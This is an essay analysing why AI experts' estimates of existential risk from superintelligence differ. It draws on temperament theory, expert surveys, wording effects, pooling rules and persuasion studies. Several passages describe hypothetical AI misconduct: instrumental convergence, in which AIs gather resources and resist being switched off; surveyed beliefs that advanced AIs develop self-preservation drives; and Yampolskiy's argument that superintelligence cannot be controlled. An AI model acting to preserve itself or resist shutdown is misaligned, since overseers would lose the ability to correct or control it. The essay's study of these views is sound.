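# Why AI experts disagree about superintelligence: beliefs, temperament and the limits of forecasting

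## The question and what would count as an answer

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could end human civilization, with estimates ranging from almost impossible to almost certain. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance at 99% or higher. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, puts it at about zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, presents the gap between these two estimates as the puzzle that a survey of AI experts should explain. Surveys also find a wide spread among less famous researchers.

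In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio asked how generally rational colleagues who share humanist values can disagree so strongly. One common reply is that the disagreement is only a matter of temperament, and that people are gloomy or sunny first and find their arguments afterwards. That reply might be right, but it can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning can be evidence against another.

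### What the numbers are about

The published probabilities of doom for Yampolskiy and LeCun vary by source. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts Yampolskiy's at 99.99%, which leaves humanity a one in ten thousand chance of escape. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* puts it at 99.999999%, which leaves one in a hundred million. LeCun's is below 0.01% in TechRadar and 0% in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026) by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues. In Axios he calls any such figure a wild guess and says only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The decimals are not measurements, and it is fairer to read LeCun's 0% as meaning too small to bother with, because under the rules of probability no evidence could raise an estimate of exactly 0.

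Both men are talking about superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Two related terms have lower thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the tasks humans do, and transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more.

In 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy all human civilization. Yampolskiy asked over what period, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy replied with an argument rather than a number. Controlling a superintelligence, he said, would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The systems keep improving, learning and eventually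 modifying themselves, all while interacting with people who want to misuse them. The victim of an ordinary hack can get a new password and recover, but extinction is permanent. So, he argued, the most complex software ever written would have to work without a bug from the first time it ran, and for a century or more after that.

Yampolskiy's claim is about what follows if people create superintelligence. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he still advised against creating it and recommended building narrow tools for single problems such as protein folding. Suppose an expert accepts his 99% but sees only a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century. Her estimate of a catastrophe from it this century is then about 50%, even though she disagrees with him only about the pace of engineering.

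His bad outcomes also include futures in which everyone is alive but wishes they were dead, ones in which machines do all the work and people lose their sense of purpose, and ones in which humans live on safely "like animals in a zoo", as well as those in which everyone is dead. LeCun dismisses the idea of a machine taking over, but he still sees danger in AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, also from 2024, he calls the concentration of power in a few companies with proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else.

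P(doom) is insiders' informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Its meaning varies. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophy paper, uses it for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amadori and colleagues group permanent subjugation with extinction because they consider it about as large and as irreversible. Here, an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Individual studies define it differently, and the differences matter.

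### Credence, prior and temperament

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%, whether or not they calculated it. Hinton puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has called his own estimates "all just gut feelings". Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. She probably still has a credence. She signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and she thinks it would be irresponsible not to talk about that risk, so she is unlikely to put it at one in a billion.

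Hinton's admission that the number wasn't calculated doesn't show where it came from. A gut feeling may just reflect disposition, as the temperament theory suggests, but it can also reflect decades of experience that the expert can't put into words.

A prior is how likely a person thinks a claim is before considering a given piece of evidence. Two experts who watch the same AI system misbehave in a test may reach different conclusions because they had different priors.

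Temperament is a lasting disposition, such as optimism, anxiety or appetite for risk, that a person brings to a question and did not get from evidence about it. A man who has always expected the worst, about exams and aeroplanes alike, has a gloomy temperament. An engineer who expects new machines to fail because she has watched them fail for twenty years might give the same P(doom), but she has a gloomy prior that she got from evidence.

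### James's clash of temperaments

The American philosopher William James gave the classic statement of the temperament view in *Pragmatism*, a series of lectures published in 1907. In the first lecture, *The Present Dilemma in Philosophy*, he said that the history of philosophy is largely a "clash of human temperaments".

James thought that a philosopher's temperament biases him more strongly than any of the impersonal arguments he offers. It "loads the evidence for him", James said, just as a fact or a principle would, and the philosopher comes to believe whichever picture of the universe suits him. He also privately feels that people of the opposite temper are incompetent, even when they argue better than he does. Because nobody accepts temperament as a reason, the strongest premise in the debate goes unmentioned, and James thought this made philosophical discussion a little insincere.

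James sorted philosophers into the "tender-minded", who go by principles and tend to be optimistic, religious and dogmatic, and the "tough-minded", who go by facts and tend to be pessimistic, irreligious and sceptical. One of his examples was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution, whose system James found vague and wooden. Half of England wanted to bury Spencer in Westminster Abbey anyway, James said, because lovers of fact felt his heart was in the right place.

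James thought that temperament influenced what philosophers believed to be true, not just how they expressed it. A belief can suit someone's temperament without being pleasant, since his tough-minded thinker is at home in a bleak universe. So the fact that nobody wants to die does not count against a Jamesian account of belief in AI doom.

James hedged the theory more than the famous line suggests. He meant it for strongly marked thinkers such as Plato and Hegel. He said most people have a mixed temperament and end up following the fashion or the most impressive philosopher in the neighbourhood, which is closer to a theory of peer groups than of temperament. He admitted that his two types were a monstrous oversimplification but insisted that the picture was true, and he supported it with portraits rather than measurements. The two types also fit the AI dispute badly. Yampolskiy argues from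 general principles, a habit James associated with optimism, but his conclusion is among the bleakest in the dispute.

### Three meanings of "it is only temperament"

On the mildest reading of the disagreement, the experts hold the same credences and differ in mood or emphasis. Bengio described his difference with Hinton in almost these terms in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). He said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, and that the main difference was that Hinton is "kind of a pessimistic person" while he is more of an optimist. The report gives no number for either man, so their credences may have differed too. A person's mood can also differ from what their credences would suggest. In the Singju Post transcript, a host tells Yampolskiy that he seems very happy about all this, and Yampolskiy answers that it is kind of interesting to watch.

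If Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's 0.01% are literal estimates, the two hold different beliefs, and mood can't fully explain their disagreement. Someone who favors the mood explanation could reply that the figures aren't literal. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI lab, a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Two experts using figures this way might choose different ones for the same state of mind. That is possible for 5% and 20%, but implausible for 99% and 0.01%.

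James's own reading is that the credences really do differ and temperament caused the difference. LeCun offers a version of this in an interview transcript that HackerNoon published, where he says that many "doomers are doomers because they don't think that people are fundamentally good". But whether people are fundamentally good is partly a factual question, so a low opinion of them may come from evidence rather than temperament. LeCun's diagnosis also misses Yampolskiy's main argument, which doesn't depend on people being bad. In Yampolskiy's account, a superintelligence kills everyone as a side effect, for instance by freezing the planet because computers run better in the cold. Someone who thought well of every human alive could accept this argument.

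If a low opinion of people leads to high estimates, a high opinion of people may have led to LeCun's low one. A temperamental cause would not show that either estimate is wrong, since anxious people are sometimes right about a danger.

The remaining possibility is that the experts have similar credences but differ in their values or in how much risk they will accept. Two Anthropic researchers were close to an example of this in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly backed him but stayed in his job. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10% and said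 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

It isn't a pure case. Neither report of the episode gives a number from Coxon, so nobody can check that the two credences match. Coxon also said that people at Anthropic keep building because they believe no one else will act responsibly. Someone could share all of Coxon's values and still hold that belief about rival companies. A clearer example is the comparison in Axios with an aircraft maker whose head of safety announces a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe. Most people would then refuse to fly. An engineer who boarded anyway might accept the estimate but tolerate more risk.

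### What each claim predicts

The alternative to all of these explanations is an ordinary difference of belief. Experts' credences would then differ because they have different information, accept different steps in the argument or start from different priors, and their dispositions would matter little. The table shows what each explanation predicts when experts answer the same question in the same words.

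| Account | Numbers people give | Effect of argument | Effect of new evidence | Worry about unrelated dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same credences, different mood | Alike | Changes the tone at most | All numbers move together | Gloomier talk, similar numbers |
| Temperament causes different credences | Far apart, and in line with separate measures of temperament | Small; people change their reasons and keep their number | Each side reads it as support | The worried give higher odds for other dangers too |
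| Same credences, different values or risk tolerance | Alike | Factual argument does little; argument about acceptable risk may do more | Numbers move together and the quarrel over what to do goes on | The worried accept less risk elsewhere, at similar odds |
| Ordinary difference of belief | Far apart, and in line with answers about particular steps | Moves people when it reaches a step they dispute | Numbers converge when it bears on such a step | No general pattern |

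A large gap between experts' P(doom) estimates is evidence against mood or values as the explanation for that gap. It doesn't show whether the gap comes from temperament or ordinary belief. Testing that requires measuring temperament independently of AI, because it would be circular to ask people how anxious AI makes them and then use their answers to explain their P(doom).

Stubbornness is weaker evidence of temperament than it seems. An expert who has heard an argument forty times won't change her mind when she hears it again, whatever her temperament. People with very different priors can also reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. A better sign of temperament is when an expert's reasons change but her estimate doesn't. For example, a sceptic might say that AI is safe because it can't make long plans, then say that planning was never the point once AI systems start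 making them. He may have had a second good reason all along, and the way to find out is to ask him beforehand what would change his mind and by how much.

The comparison with other dangers has a similar flaw. Someone who thinks governments bungle emergencies will give higher odds to a lethal pandemic, a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe, and may have good historical reasons to. The most useful comparisons are therefore with dangers that share as few causes with AI as possible, such as a supervolcano.

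Different rows may apply to different experts. Hinton and Bengio might differ in mood while Yampolskiy and LeCun differ in belief, and a single expert's number might reflect both disposition and argument. An answer should therefore estimate how much of the gap between experts each cause accounts for. If two groups of experts stood 40 percentage points apart, and the gap shrank to 32 once researchers compared only people of similar temperament, then temperament would explain part of the gap but not all of it.

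## What surveys show about the size and shape of the disagreement

The gap between Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates is a poor guide to how far AI experts in general disagree, because both men are well known partly for how extreme their estimates are. It would be better to ask the same questions of people who weren't chosen for their opinions, and two large survey projects come close to doing this.

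### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a standing panel about AI since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the panel, called LEAP. LEAP has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

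The experts are computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. The institute looked for the sort of person a policymaker would consult. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists took part, and people who agree to fill in long surveys about AI may think the subject is more important than those who don't. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to make the panel resemble the lists in observable traits, and their main results held. But reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion that are unrelated to those traits.

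Members put in more work than people usually do for a survey. In each of the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90, and they wrote out reasons as well as numbers. The institute sets the rules for judging outcomes in advance and ties pay to accuracy. Pay can do little to improve forecasts about 2100, because nobody can score them for decades, and nobody could ever score a correct forecast of extinction.

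In the early waves, the experts gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while the public gave 22%. Because the panel's members stay the same, the Forecasting Research Institute can also repeat old questions, as it did with one on AI's effect on society for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### What the panel expects to go wrong

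The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about disasters of two sizes. The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

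The larger was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That would be some 800 million deaths, well short of extinction. The institute asked how likely this was if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as just a capable assistant, and if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows.

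| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If every expert accepted the two figures for 2100, their overall estimates would all lie between 2% and 10%, even if some were certain that progress will be slow and others that it will be rapid. Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates are both far outside that range. Disagreement about pace can't produce a gap that wide unless people also disagree about how dangerous AI would be at a given pace.

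The superforecasters were the more pessimistic group about the smaller disaster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, cites an earlier comparison in which superforecasters were less pessimistic than experts about extinction. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. These were different panels four years apart, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it fits the view that serious accidents are likely but probably won't lead to extinction, which is neither optimistic nor pessimistic about AI in general. Some Wave 9 forecasters argued for something similar, expecting warning events to bring in protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

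### Doubt within experts and disagreement between them

On many LEAP questions, experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of experts predicted that drugs discovered by AI will bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter predicted less than 10%. A quarter gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and a quarter gave it less than 30%.

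Experts also doubt their own forecasts. For many quantities, LEAP members give a low, a middle and a high forecast. They think the truth has a 25% chance of being below the low one and a 25% chance of being above the high one. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030 and gave 9% as the low figure. Murphy and colleagues used these answers to estimate that 49% of the total variation in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts, across all the questions on which members could express uncertainty.

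The calculation relies on the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If X is the quantity and J is an expert picked at random from the panel, then

Var(X) = E[Var(X | J)] + Var(E[X | J])

The first term is the average of the experts' own variances, and the second is the variance of their mean forecasts. Suppose one expert's forecast has a mean of 20 and another's has a mean of 40, both with a standard deviation of 10. Each forecast has a variance of 10², or 100, so the first term is 100. The two means lie 10 below and 10 above their average of 30, so the second term is also 100. The total variance is 200, split evenly between the two terms. LEAP found a nearly even split.

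An even split can still mean substantial disagreement, as it does in this example. If the first expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, she gives only about a 2% chance to any value above 40, the centre of her colleague's forecast. Her colleague considers her central forecast similarly unlikely. Even so, much of the uncertainty about AI would remain if the experts agreed. If LEAP's experts all came to share the same mean forecast but each stayed as uncertain as before, the variance would fall by 51% but the standard deviation by only 30%.

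The 49% and 51% don't apply to P(doom). Drug revenue can take many values, so an expert can give a middle value and separately say how unsure she is. Extinction either happens or it doesn't. If we code extinction as 1 and survival as 0, an expert who gives extinction a probability of p has a variance of p(1 − p), which depends only on p. An expert who says 10% after twenty years of study therefore has the same variance, 0.09, as one who says 10% because she has no idea.

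The law of total variance still holds for a yes-or-no event, but it can make a large disagreement look small. If one expert gives a probability of 0.12% and another gives 20%, about 89% of the total variance counts as the experts' own uncertainty and only 11% as disagreement, even though one estimate is more than 160 times the other. For such events, the spread of the credences themselves is more informative. Researchers could also ask each expert how far she expects her estimate to move over the next year, which might distinguish an estimate based on twenty years of study from a guess.

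### Two camps or a wide middle

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest-running series of such credences. It has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. In October 2023 it got answers from 2,778 of them, and Grace and her co-authors published the journal version of the results in 2025. They asked respondents to assume that there will at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad.

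Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. This group made up about a third of the whole sample and would be hard to classify as either "doomers" or "accelerationists". Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

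AI Impacts concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists, and that high hopes usually go with dire concerns. The first claim is a little strong, because the other 52% of the optimists, about 35% of the sample, gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and some of them may be as sure as LeCun. 36% of respondents gave zero to at least one of the two extremes, which makes it less likely that people put a token 5% in the last box just to avoid leaving it empty.

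AI Impacts collected answers for a newer round of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, gives the details. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. The answers were also more than 18 months old, a long time in AI, when they were published.

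Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers in that round gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more, with some going all the way to 100%. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. That is fair as a remark about the size of the disagreement, because a 25% risk is 25 times a 1% risk, but it misses the shape. About half of the researchers gave something from 1% to 25%, so the field isn't split into one camp near zero and another near certainty. Most people would call a 25% risk serious, and many would say the same of a 1% risk.

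LEAP's tenth wave, from June and July 2026, is consistent with this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid AI progress and 85 after slow progress. The median forecast for yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. So the panel expects rapid progress to bring longer lives as well as a larger chance of catastrophe. Group medians can't show that the same people expect both, but the AI Impacts figures can, because they are based on comparing each person's answers.

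People with both high hopes and high fears are common, which counts against the simplest version of the temperament theory. If that version were right, such people would be rare, because optimism would raise a person's hopes and lower her fears, and pessimism would do the reverse. Temperament might still affect how someone divides probability between extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, or how much she assigns to the moderate outcomes in between.

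Researchers also differ about how fast they want AI to progress. In 2023, 35% told AI Impacts that they would feel most optimistic if AI progress were slower over the next five years, 39% if it were faster and 27% if it kept its current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have moved a long way in three years, but the two surveys are hard to compare because one asked what would make researchers optimistic and the other asked what they favoured.

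### How wording creates disagreement and hides it

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to random groups of respondents, so a large difference between the groups must come from the wording. The biggest effect was on timing. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers should be close. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the newer round, the dates were 2042 and 2098.

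Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. The versions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the people asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Both groups came from the same population, but if two separate surveys had produced their answers, commentators would probably be writing about two schools of thought.

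A smaller change to the question also had a clear effect. As a group, respondents asked to name the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away. The figure was 34 years for those asked for its probability by fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

On the risk itself, wording mattered less. AI Impacts used three direct versions in 2023:

- the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, to which 47% of respondents gave at least 10%;
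- the chance that human inability to control advanced AI systems causes it, to which 51% did;
- the first version again with a limit of 100 years, to which 41% did.

All respondents also answered the question about five outcomes, and 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad ones. The median answer was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the one about losing control. AI Impacts' *FAQ* therefore describes as robust the finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar.

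That claim holds up, but the 10% is odd. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference between 47% and 51% is also small enough to be chance, given the size of the groups. It looks large in the medians only because respondents favor round numbers. When many choose 5% or 10% and few choose anything in between, a few respondents moving across the middle doubles the median. The same caution applies to the rise from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, because only 51% of researchers in the newer round gave at least 10%, across the three direct versions.

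The Forecasting Research Institute found a far stronger effect in a 2023 study of answer formats. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a one-in-so-many chance and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median answer was one in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second, which suggests that many people who write "5%" in a survey have no definite small probability in mind.

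Experts who agree about AI's risks can give different estimates when surveys define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over three rounds. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress. But the first survey counted a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, while LEAP's definition required a tenth of humanity to die, so the same person could consistently give both answers.

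Wording can also make people who disagree look alike, as it did in a question from LEAP's first wave. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. It then asked members what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported in the original November 2025 paper as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

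But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Suppose one LEAP member thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be so spectacular that the whole panel votes "rapid", and a 50% chance that no one will. The average share she expects is 50%, so that is her answer. Another member is certain that progress will be ambiguous and the panel will split evenly, so he also answers 50%. Their answers are identical even though she thinks spectacular progress has a 50% chance and he thinks it has none.

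The two quantities are equal if everyone on the panel is certain to agree in 2030 about what happened, but people already disagree about the present. When the survey came out, some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while others thought that scenario described something close to AGI. The institute corrected the paper in December 2025 after readers pointed out the problem. The paper now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

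### How the pooling rule changes the answer

A single number for a divided group can depend heavily on the rule used to combine the answers. For the experts at 0.12% and 20%, the simple average is about 10%. Another common rule is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds are about 0.0012 for the first expert and 0.25 for the second. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives about 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 0.0173/1.0173, or 1.7%.

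The simple average hardly depends on how low the sceptic's estimate is. If she says one in a million instead of 0.12%, the average stays at 10%, while the geometric mean falls to 0.05%. If she says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other expert says.

Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates show how fragile this can be. With 99% for Yampolskiy and 0.01% for LeCun, the simple average is about 50% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. If we instead use the 99.999999% that TechRadar printed for Yampolskiy, the average is still about 50%, but the geometric mean gives 99%, even though the extra nines reflect no additional evidence.

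The average suits someone who thinks that one of the two experts is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense for someone who thinks that both experts are reading the same evidence, with errors that multiply or divide the true odds. With the geometric mean, new evidence that doubles both experts' odds also doubles the pooled odds, which isn't generally true of the average. But choosing between the rules requires a view about why the experts differ, which is itself in dispute.

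Most researchers who survey hundreds of people report the median answer, which doesn't change when someone near the top moves from 90% to 99.999999%. For the same reason, the median leaves out much of the variation in their answers. In AI Impacts' newer round, the median risk was 10%, but the mean was 18.3% because a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. A newspaper could print either figure as what AI researchers believe, and a reader who saw both might think they came from two different groups.

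## Whether more information and argument close the gap

The simplest explanation for why one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 25% is that one knows something the other doesn't. Many AI researchers have never studied the case for catastrophe, and some people who worry about it rarely talk to a well-informed sceptic. If this explains the disagreement, their estimates should move closer when they read, listen and argue.

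### Who knows the arguments

Field found some support for this in his survey. He emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, about two thirds of them academics. All had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

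One of the four ideas was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI built to prove theorems and an AI built to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its job if someone switched it off. Both would therefore have a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, although nobody gave them either aim. The idea matters to the case for catastrophe because it explains how a machine could become dangerous without malice.

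Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Even so, most of these AI professionals probably couldn't have explained it.

The people who knew least about AI safety also tended to worry least. Field describes two clusters of belief. People in the "AI as controllable tool" cluster expect future AIs to have no goals of their own, think users can always switch them off, and consider catastrophic risks overstated. People in the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable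 than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field found the clusters by linking statements whose answers had a correlation of at least 0.25. Someone who holds one belief in a cluster is therefore more likely to hold the others, but this doesn't show that experts fall into two separate groups. Height and weight are also correlated, even though people's sizes vary continuously. The average answer to most of the disputed statements was near the middle of the scale, which fits larger surveys that found many experts between the two extremes.

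The link with knowledge is also weak, and it doesn't show that learning more would make skeptics worry. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The cause could also run either way. Reading about AI safety may make people worry, but worried people may also read more about it, and some of them make it their job. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of Field's respondents, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where he did the study. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that the risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. In a sample this small, a few people who took up safety research because they were already worried can produce a correlation, even if reading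 about instrumental convergence has never changed anyone's mind.

People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 37% of Field's respondents knew more about instrumental convergence than its name, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the concept predicts.

Field tested the effect of reading more directly with a small experiment. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, about the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. The others were Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies in general, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly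 towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the WIRED article.

Field thinks this supports the idea that experts have robust worldviews, but the evidence is weak. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

### An evening of argument

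An hour of argument raised people's estimates of AI risk at a Harvard event in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made his case for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, followed by 13 minutes of audience questions. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

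| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between familiarity and estimates. This counts against the obvious explanation that the better-informed people had already taken in the arguments, since they should then have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Perhaps the effect of such a talk wears off, or people who keep reading also find better objections. Newcomers who choose to attend a talk with that title are also likely to be more worried already than most newcomers.

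The study can't show which of these is right. It had no comparison group and covered a single evening, only two of the ten experts changed their views at all, and some listeners may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Still, the results suggest that a first exposure to the arguments can change people's views considerably, and that further exposure has less effect. If so, missing information might explain why some researchers have never thought about the risk, but it would explain less of the disagreement between Yampolskiy and LeCun.

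### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute ran a harder test from June to October 2022, in which people who disagreed tried to convince each other. In this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on various dangers estimated the chances of human extinction and of lesser catastrophes by 2100. They worked together, discussed their reasons and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

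In the tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, the gap mentioned earlier. For a catastrophe from AI, which the organisers defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. The groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but disagreed about extinction. Experts also gave higher odds than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and from biological threats, though the difference was much larger for AI.

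Critics had several explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also had to cover a dozen other questions, was too little. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a constant topic, that he had mostly forgotten some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he wasn't ready to argue with them.

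### Eight weeks with the other side

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a follow-up partly to test these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work out together what divides them and what would settle it. The study ran in April and May 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a version by Rosenberg and Karger, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

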